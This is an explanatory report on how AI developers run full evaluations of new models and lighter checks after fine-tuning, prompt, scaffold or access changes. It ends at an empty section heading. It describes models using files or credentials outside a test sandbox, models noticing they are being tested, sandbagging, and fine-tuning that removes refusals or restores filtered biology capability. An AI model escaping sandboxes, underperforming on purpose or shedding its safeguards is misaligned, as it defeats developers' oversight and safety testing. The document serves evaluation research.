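# Full evaluations of new AI models and light re-evaluations after fine-tuning, prompting or scaffolding changes

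## What is evaluated, and what can change afterwards

Companies that build large AI models test them before release. The tests cover what a model can do (for instance, break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon), how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards work. An evaluation is a set of these tests and the conclusion that the developer or an outside body draws from them. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models, and nine of those policies dealt with when or how often to evaluate, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

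Models keep changing after release. A developer may train a model further, rewrite its instructions, connect it to a search engine or let it work for longer before it answers. Repeating the whole evaluation after each change would be slow and expensive, but doing no new tests would mean relying on old results for a version nobody has tested. Developers therefore need a way to tell which changes need another full evaluation, which need new tests of the affected part, and which need only a quick check. That depends first on exactly what they tested originally.

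### The configuration under test

An evaluation of "a model" tests a configuration with several parts, most of which can change while the name stays the same. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, placed before the user's message, in which the developer or a business customer says how the model should behave. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, planning steps or repeated attempts. A tool is anything outside the model that it can call on, such as a web search or a program that runs code.

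Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. A model that can write out pages of working, or try a problem fifty times and keep the best attempt, uses far more than one that must reply at once. Safeguards are the measures that stop a capability from causing harm: trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts. Access is how users reach the model, whether through a chat window, a programming interface, a service that lets them train their own variant, or by downloading the weights.

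Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, sort most of these parts under two headings. A system's identity covers its architecture and parameters, its name and version, and whether it is a fine-tuned variant. Its operational context covers how it is accessed, settings such as temperature (which controls how random the output is), tools, and limits on tokens or queries. If a test report gives the identity but omits the context, readers cannot tell later whether the product in use is still the one the testers evaluated.

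*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed method for firms that want to test AI in their own workflows, is stricter. It treats the tested system as a fixed bundle that includes even the human reviewers and their rules for escalating a problem, so two deployments of one model with different review arrangements count as two systems. Any change to the bundle triggers a re-evaluation. The bundle seems right as a definition of what is tested, but re-evaluating after every change would be impractical, at least where an evaluation takes weeks of expert work. Correcting a spelling mistake in a system prompt would require as much testing as a new round of training.

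Changing one part can also affect another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) points out that current programming interfaces have a single slot for the system prompt, which developers use for both safety instructions and scaffold configuration. An engineer who rewrites the prompt to make a new tool work may therefore also be editing safety rules. The paper recommends evaluating the model, prompt and scaffold together.

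Findings about dangerous capabilities also depend on the configuration. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the higher of the company's two capability thresholds for cybersecurity. (A capability threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards.) OpenAI found that Astra can discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", and this finding does not cover Astra without those tools.

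### Kinds of change

The table lists the changes that developers most often make to a model they have already evaluated.

| Change | What it consists of | Part it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | More training, on chosen examples or with rewards for good answers | Weights, and with them any trained refusals |
| Distillation | Training a second, usually smaller model on the outputs of the first | Weights: the result is a separate model |
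| Quantization | Storing the weights at lower numerical precision, to make the model cheaper to run | Weights, through rounding |
| New system prompt | Different standing instructions | System prompt, including any safety rules in it |
| New tools or scaffold | Search, code running, memory, planning steps, automatic retries | Tools and scaffold |
| Larger inference budget | More working, or more attempts, per question | Inference compute |
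| Opening a fine-tuning service | Customers train their own variants on the developer's servers | Access at first, then the weights of every variant |
| Releasing the weights | Anyone may download and run the model | Access at first, then any part a user cares to alter |

Old results may not carry over to a new prompt, tool or budget, even though the model's weights stay the same. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a small experiment that tested three models, with their weights fixed, under four scaffolds, from a plain chatbot to one built to help users check the model's answers. That last scaffold raised one measure of Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour to the top of the scale and had no detectable effect on GPT-4o. The experiment had only 180 observations across twelve combinations of model and scaffold, so it could easily have missed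 a modest effect on GPT-4o. Still, the Claude result shows that a score can change a lot without any training.

Opening up access to a model lets more people alter it, even though the model itself is unchanged at first. The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, on 29 October 2026, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026), a Japanese news digest. Anyone with enough hardware can retrain a model like that and run it without its developer's filters, so earlier tests of those filters have little bearing on what a determined user can get from it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, lists enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights among the changes after which an earlier assessment may no longer apply.

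### Capability, propensity and safeguard tests

A capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to. Measuring it takes elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance through prompting, fine-tuning, tools or repeated attempts. OpenAI describes testing with the most capable system settings, the best available scaffolds, and a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds; if the weights will be public, testers should also fine-tune the model. The company regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. A capability result can therefore become outdated even if the model hasn't changed.

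A propensity is what a model tends to do in ordinary use, without anyone pushing it. Propensities are difficult to test because the conditions have to look like normal work. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, a second AI model plays the user, writes the system prompt, defines the tools and makes up their outputs. On its own, this second model often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. So the institute reverse-engineered Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, by inspecting the requests it sends, and built a scaffold that imitates its tools and context management.

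A safeguard test checks whether a protective measure works. Testers send the model harmful requests, disguised in various ways, and count how many get through.

One change can affect one of these results and leave the others alone. Suppose an assistant helps people with household accounts, and its developer gives it a tool that runs short programs. The assistant often got the total wrong when it added up two hundred receipts unaided, but now it writes a three-line program and gets the total right. Its capability has increased for sums and for anything else a program can do, including parts of a cyberattack. The developer hasn't changed the weights or the safety instructions, so the assistant may well refuse to forge a receipt as reliably as before, and it may be as likely as before to mention that some receipts are illegible. A developer who repeated only the refusal test would find no difference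 and might conclude that the tool was harmless.

The other two results can also change independently. A line in the system prompt telling the assistant to flag illegible receipts changes a propensity but not its arithmetic, and a new filter against forged invoices changes only a safeguard. But a change is not guaranteed to affect only one result. A code-running tool also makes new actions possible, such as deleting the user's files, which propensity tests of the earlier version could not have covered.

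### Full evaluations and light checks

A full evaluation assesses a model against every risk in scope to find out how dangerous it can be. It includes strong elicitation, expert or outside testing where needed, and a written conclusion. The baseline is the last version to have had a full evaluation, together with the settings the testers used. A light check is a smaller, mostly automated set of tests on a changed version, used to find out whether the earlier conclusion still holds.

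A light check therefore relies on the full evaluation's conclusions. If the full evaluation missed a capability, a check that finds no difference between the new version and the baseline repeats the mistake. The new version also has to be compared with the baseline, not just the previous release, because a series of barely distinguishable updates can add up to a large change. The tests have to stay the same too. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes the software that decides whether a new version may go into use, and notes that the choice of benchmarks and pass marks is itself a setting. If that setting changes between two versions, their results are no longer directly comparable.

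OpenAI uses a similar pair of terms but divides them differently. Its "Scalable Evaluations" are automated tests with warning levels set beforehand. Its "Deep Dives" can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. Every model the framework covers goes through the automated tests, and an internal safety group may ask for a deep dive if it wants more evidence. A new flagship whose automated results stay below the warning levels can in principle pass without a deep dive, so a new model does not necessarily get a full evaluation.

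### Faster releases and unhelpful version names

One reason the framework gives for relying on automated tests is that advances in reasoning, where models work through a problem at length before answering, allow OpenAI to release better models more often and with less training than before. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's accompanying post, describes improvements arriving "sometimes without major new training runs". A big training run used to be an obvious occasion for a new evaluation, because it is expensive and nobody in the company can overlook it, but improvements made without one provide no such obvious occasion. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

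Releases have come quickly since. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper article, counts 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, or nearly one a week. OpenAI released 14 of them. Its sequence runs from GPT-5.3-Codex in February through GPT-5.4 in March, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in September to GPT-6.2, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates to 17 November. The count supports the claim about frequency, but it mixes small, cheap models with flagships and doesn't show how much training went into each, so the claim about training remains open.

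There is also some pressure in the other direction. The day after GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that new safety requirements were slowing its releases and that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The public Astra line therefore went straight from 6 to 6.2. By OpenAI's own figures, relayed in FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), the newer model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multi-step professional work.

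Nobody could have predicted that number from the name, and Anthropic's model names are no more informative. Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, is numbered just one step above Mythos 5.1. Anthropic put its recent models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives rates of 39% for Mythos 5, 21% for 5.1 and 3.1% for 5.2. That is a very large change in propensity, though perhaps not quite as large as it looks, because Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was in a test. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

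Capability changed by a different amount, which depends on who measured it. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) gives this as 14.4% more than Mythos 5.1, so the older model must have found about 78%. Help Net Security quotes an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as saying that the new version roughly doubled the old one's results in scanning campaigns on real code. The two figures need not conflict, because the campaigns were separate and earlier ones had already removed many of the easier bugs, but they would lead a developer to rather different decisions about how much to re-test.

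Models with different names can also have the same weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model, and so were Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organisations generally have to pass a verification programme to use it. However, Help Net Security reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without verification through Claude Security, a code-scanning service. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Blocks fell by about 55% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Counting blocks can't show whether that is true, because it measures how often a filter steps in, not how hard it is to get past.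 Tests of the underlying model's capabilities apply to both Fable and Mythos, but Fable's filters need separate tests.

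## What a full evaluation involves and what it can establish

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is a good template for a full evaluation because it lists what the company had to show before it could treat a model as safely below a capability threshold. Anthropic had to map the ways the model could cause serious harm, test for the skills involved, try hard to elicit those skills, and forecast how much the results might later improve. A comprehensive rewrite replaced this text in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), but most of the steps still match what the company did with its models that autumn.

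The list puts the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach any threshold unless widely accessible techniques for improving it advanced surprisingly fast. If the evaluation was inconclusive or showed otherwise, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, which meant strengthening its safeguards and then checking the model against the next threshold up.

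OpenAI has no fixed list of this kind. Its deep dives check whether the automated tests are right about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can include any work its internal Safety Advisory Group requests.

### Threat models and tests

A threat model describes how a harm could come about: who would attempt it, how, where they would get stuck without the AI, and what damage would follow. Anthropic had to argue that it had mapped the most likely and most serious threat models, and that none of those it left untested carried substantial risk. It is hard to argue that such a list is missing nothing important, because evaluators can only check the dangers they have thought of.

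Testers then break each threat model into skills they can measure. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from idea to release. Specialists write tests for these stages, including questions about troubleshooting laboratory work.

Higher thresholds require harder tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model at its release on 1 September, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic used long virology tasks and questions about laboratory images to test for CB-1. For CB-2, it needed problems that even experts find hard, with answers the model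 could not have seen in training.

One of the CB-2 tests comes from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed laboratory measurement. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score higher. Dyno has given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. Mythos 5.1 scored above the group's 75th percentile on design and above its 90th on prediction. Anthropic treats a good result as an early indicator, because designing a sequence is only one step towards a weapon.

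Version 2.2 also required a check that results came from the model's abilities and not from quirks of the test. Anthropic's virology image test shows why this check is needed. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the test's old software, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 after Anthropic updated it to support newer models' settings. Their ranking reversed although neither model had changed. Anthropic doesn't regard differences of this size as meaningful, which seems right, but that means the test can't detect small changes between model versions.

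### Elicitation

A test score depends on how hard evaluators try to draw out a model's capabilities. Version 2.2 told evaluators to assume that attackers might bypass a model's refusals or steal its weights, and so to test a version without safety training. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add with scaffolds, further fine-tuning and expert prompting, which can greatly change the results.

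For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's expert testers generally worked with a "helpful-only" version from earlier in training, which lacked the usual safeguards, while the automated CB-2 tests ran on the final version. The helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, and Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses the experts noticed were worse in it than in the released model. The company says this modestly lowers its confidence. So even a full evaluation combines results from several versions of a model and assumes that results from one version apply to another.

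Developers can also leave out techniques that work. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its evaluations had not used basic methods, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, or asking it to reason in writing first. It judged that there was a low risk that it had badly underestimated its models.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to either use an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

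### Expert red-teaming and outside evaluators

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to plan an attack with the model's help and then judge how useful it was. Anthropic's testers rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists put the model on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The panel was small and divided, so the written comments are more informative than the scores. Reviewers described yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses, errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, and optimistic plans that the model revised only when someone challenged it. Users who didn't know the subject carried forward these errors, which more knowledgeable users tended to catch.

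The results of a separate exercise were more worrying. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had to devise a defence for crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the teams had plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The plant-disease teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best general team beat one of the plant-disease teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that the model can make up for a good deal of missing expertise.

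Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, mainly because people who worked with the model saw few new ideas, poor strategic judgement and badly calibrated technical advice. The automated scores can't have been the basis for this conclusion, since the model passed the marks Anthropic had set for notable capability on both CB-2 tests. These observations are the hardest part of the evaluation to automate, so a later check that used only automated tests would leave out the evidence that mattered most.

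Outside evaluators offer some protection against a developer's blind spots, depending on how much access they have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only put questions to the model and read its answers. At the middle level, they can also fine-tune it on their own data and see some of its internal workings. At the highest, they have full access to those workings. The paper suggests that the lowest level might be enough for a minor update and that a large jump in capability calls for more. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 tests itself. The outside testing included work on automated AI research by METR, a non-profit evaluator. OpenAI commits to independent testing of capabilities where it thinks a release warrants deeper study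 and such testing is "available and feasible".

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The most direct way to learn whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to give the model to some people but not others and compare their results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial of this kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants attempted five tasks that together imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

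The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference just missed statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

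The models may have helped despite this result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A standard sample-size calculation suggests that reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take around 300 people in each group, four times as many as took part. The trial does support a limit on the size of the effect. It also gives a reason for caution about benchmarks, because models that beat experts on written biology questions gave novices modest help in the lab, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

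The result was also soon out of date. The trial ran for about eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and participants got the last new model, Claude Opus 4.1, four days before the end. By the time the paper came out on 18 February 2026, Anthropic had already published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst case, or what happens when developers build additional tools around the models. A developer that ran such a trial for every update would always be running one, since new versions now come out more often than every eight weeks.

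### The forecast, the report and the decision

Before writing up its findings, a developer following Anthropic's version 2.2 had to forecast informally how much publicly available elicitation techniques would improve before the next full evaluation, and how the model would do on the same tasks in that evaluation. Anthropic described both as open research questions.

The company then put the findings in a Capability Report, which had to include a positive case that the model was far enough from the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, decided whether to release the model. If they chose to release it, they first had to share the report and any feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company.

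At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reads a similar report and makes recommendations, and leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a holistic judgement, so a model that passes a preset score isn't automatically found to have crossed the threshold.

The conclusions in a written report apply as of a particular date, and the product can change soon afterwards. OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra with a system card on 3 September. On 22 September it added results from updated versions of some alignment tests, which measure propensities. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", a new line of always-on agents that run on the same model.

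### Time and cost

A full evaluation's duration is easier to state than its cost. The table lists some published durations, from shortest to longest.

| Part of the evaluation | Duration |
|---|---|
| One attempt by a model at the RNA problem (Anthropic) | Up to two hours of tool use; each model made eight attempts |
| Crop-defence exercise (Anthropic) | 16 hours |
| Outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 (Charnock and colleagues) | A week or less |
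| Outside testing under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Charnock and colleagues) | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |
| Whole assessment and decision under version 2.2 (Anthropic) | Ideally about a month |
| Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | Eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours |

The automated tests take hours, but the human studies take weeks and are hard to shorten. Participants in the laboratory trial attended 37 sessions on average, or more than 22,000 paid hours in total, not counting the staff, the laboratory or the independent statistician. OpenAI's cybersecurity finding about Astra followed "weeks of testing", according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

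Charnock and colleagues explain that outside evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious problems using existing tools, but usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat a test that went wrong. With longer access, the developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days, so the version tested may no longer be close to the one on sale. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed better elicitation, and lengthened the interval to six months.

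Developers leave out some tests when they think the results won't change their conclusions. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, for models that don't advance the state of the art. It also skipped its automated tests of AI research for Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already exceeded the best human scores on many of them. The company judged whether the model could replace its researchers mostly from their experience of using it in daily work.

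### What the conclusion covers

A full evaluation supports a limited claim. Under version 2.2, a favourable conclusion meant roughly that a moderately resourced group, without confidential information or a large custom-built system, was unlikely to get the model over the threshold before the next full evaluation. That conclusion may not hold if a government has resources that the evaluators never tried to imitate, if the developer ships a version with new tools, or if the next evaluation comes late. It also covers only the model's capability, not its propensity.

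When a model does something dangerous in a test, that establishes that it can. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can hack without a person guiding each step, and no later improvement in prompting could make that untrue of the version OpenAI tested. A failure shows only that the testers didn't succeed with the methods and time they had, so OpenAI calls such results lower bounds. Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 has the same limitation. The company found that better prompting and scaffolds partly corrected Mythos 5.1's weaknesses, although the gaps in knowledge and original ideas remained despite persistent effort.

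### The safety margin and its weakness

Developers try to allow for this with a safety margin, requiring the measured result to fall well short of the threshold. The model passes only if *s* + *m* < *T*, where *s* is the score the testers obtained, *m* is the margin, and *T* is the score that would indicate the dangerous capability. The margin has to cover measurement error, capability that the testers failed to elicit, and any improvement before the next full evaluation.

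Suppose *T* is 60% and a model scores 35%. A developer that allows 5 points for error and 15 for better elicitation has a margin *m* of 20 points, so the model passes with 5 points to spare. If someone then publishes a scaffold that adds 30 points, the model scores 65% and is over the threshold. The original score was still accurate, but *m* was too small, and the developer had to choose it before anyone knew what the scaffold could do.

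Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set the margin as a sixfold buffer in scale, so a model that passed should still be below the threshold if the company scaled it up by a factor of six. To test for this buffer, evaluators need to know what a model's score today implies about the larger model. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on past observations and rough predictions instead. The company thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but said proper quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

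Version 2.2 kept a margin without solving this problem. In a footnote, Anthropic said it left headroom in case a customer fine-tuned the model through one of its services or a thief improved stolen weights, and that such effects were very difficult to estimate. However, if a model came out just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow less further training than usual until stronger safeguards were ready.

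Another way to build in a margin is to test for something easier than the real danger. To rule out that a model could automate AI research, Anthropic checked whether it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that failed these was presumably a long way from doing a researcher's whole job. This works only while models keep failing the easier test. By February 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its lower threshold for automated AI research had become increasingly difficult to rule out, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". For biological weapons, it had stopped relying on a margin below CB-1. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having that capability, though it doesn't claim to be certain, and depends on filters, access controls and monitoring to keep the risk low.

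## How fine-tuning changes a model that has been evaluated

The safety margin in a full evaluation has to cover whatever later training adds to the model, which Anthropic found very difficult to estimate. Fine-tuning experiments give some idea of the amount. They also show that training can weaken a model's refusals and change its behaviour on subjects absent from the training data. A developer who measures only the intended improvement can miss both effects.

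### How fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the desired answer, and training adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Many developers fine-tune a model by training only a small correction to its weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA* in the fine-tuned model, where *B* and *A* are much thinner matrices. The dimension they share, called the rank, determines how many numbers are trained. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, *B* and *A* together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*.

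Even a small correction from fine-tuning applies to every input, so training a model on tax questions also changes the calculation it performs when someone asks it for malware. Only tests can show whether that change matters.

### How much capability fine-tuning adds

Ordinary fine-tuning can greatly raise scores on the target task. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters. The larger Llama model solved 46% of a set of school maths problems before fine-tuning and 68% afterwards. Some of this gain may have come from learning the expected answer format. The researchers extracted the answers automatically and note that differences in format could have made some models look worse than they were.

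It is harder to know what a skilled, well-funded attacker could add. OpenAI studied this before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but who couldn't have built such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's best training methods on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

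They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it for each dangerous field. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory protocols to which another model had added errors. For cybersecurity, they gave it a terminal and 264 practice hacking challenges, and kept a harder set of professional challenges for the final test. They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own o3, which the company had judged to be below High, the lower of its two capability thresholds.

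The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model did better than the human experts. That jump overstates the gain in capability, because part of it comes from removing the refusals. To measure the capability gain alone, a developer has to compare the fine-tuned model with a version of the released model that doesn't refuse. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols, although the researchers had built training data for that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3.

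Training made much less difference in cybersecurity. The score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance, and no version could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either, because the trained model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, and the model had already received extensive training in working independently.

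OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The study is good evidence about that model at that time, but it may not have found the most capable version that fine-tuning could produce. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple scaffolds, and they didn't try restoring the biology data that OpenAI had filtered from the original training. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those.

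Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, did a similar fine-tuning study to find the worst-case capabilities of Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) also describes internal tests and work by four outside organisations. The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

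OpenAI also justified the release partly by what other open-weight models could already do. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could carry open-weight models past a threshold. Few developers test their open-weight models thoroughly enough to notice this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation standards the paper proposes, and most met none.

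Fine-tuning can add much more when the original developer has deliberately left out some training data. Evo2-7B is a biology model whose developers excluded data on viruses that infect humans. Researchers at the data company Scale AI restored the missing capability in 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. They also found traces of the knowledge in the model before fine-tuning, which may help explain why so little training was enough. If a full evaluation finds that such a model lacks a dangerous capability, that finding may not hold after even light fine-tuning.

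### How often harmless training weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that models could become more willing to answer harmful requests after training on ordinary, harmless data. Other researchers have since found the same effect, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists it as an accident risk for anyone who customises a model. But the effect doesn't always appear, and its size depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

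Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave their four models 1,840 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning them on harmless tasks. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard, an automated judge, classed as harmful. The figure for each fine-tuned model is from the version that did best on its task.

| Training data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
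| School maths | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Yes/no reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Eleven of the sixteen rates went up and five went down. Most of the increases are small, and Qwen 4B, which started with the worst rate, improved on three of the four tasks. The two alarming figures, both for multiple-choice training, are probably largely measurement error. The models had learned to answer with a single letter, and they often answered harmful requests the same way. The researchers looked at such replies from Qwen 4B and found that Llama Guard had classed many of them as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm.

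The choice of test also affected the results. After maths training, Llama 8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original on one set of requests and more on another. As Llama 1B was fine-tuned on general instructions, its rate of harmful answers fell, but it complied with more requests, according to a second judge. This can happen because a model can respond to a dangerous question with safe general information.

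Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly argue that researchers should choose fine-tuning settings as a practitioner would, by taking the version of the model that performs best on the intended task, and then measure the safety of that version. Anyone who fine-tunes a model has to choose the rank, the layers to adapt, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and earlier safety studies often chose these settings more or less arbitrarily. For example, the studies of two well-known methods for protecting refusals during fine-tuning used different settings, harmful questions and judges, so nobody can tell from the published results which method works better.

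When fine-tuning stops can reverse a study's conclusion about whether it made a model more harmful. In the experiments, harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and then less common again, while accuracy on the task kept improving. A study that stopped after one pass would have reported an increase in harmful answers that a developer who trained to the best accuracy might never see. Nobody yet knows why refusals became more common again.

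The same approach shows that a protective method can reduce accuracy. SafeLoRA, one of the two protective methods, adjusts the learned correction after training to keep it close to the changes made by the original safety training. For Llama 8B fine-tuned on science data, the safest SafeLoRA version cut harmful answers from 3.6% to 3.3% but also cut accuracy from 74% to 68%. For Qwen 8B on the same data, even the safest SafeLoRA version gave more harmful answers than ordinary fine-tuning.

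The argument is convincing for a developer who wants a useful product, though the researchers tested only LoRA, in English, on models with at most eight billion parameters. It applies less to an attacker, who may accept some loss of accuracy to remove the refusals. Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND, whose team tampered with several open-weight models, describes removing their safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost" in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026). A developer that releases weights should therefore assume that someone will remove the refusals, however its own fine-tuning affects them.

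### How narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

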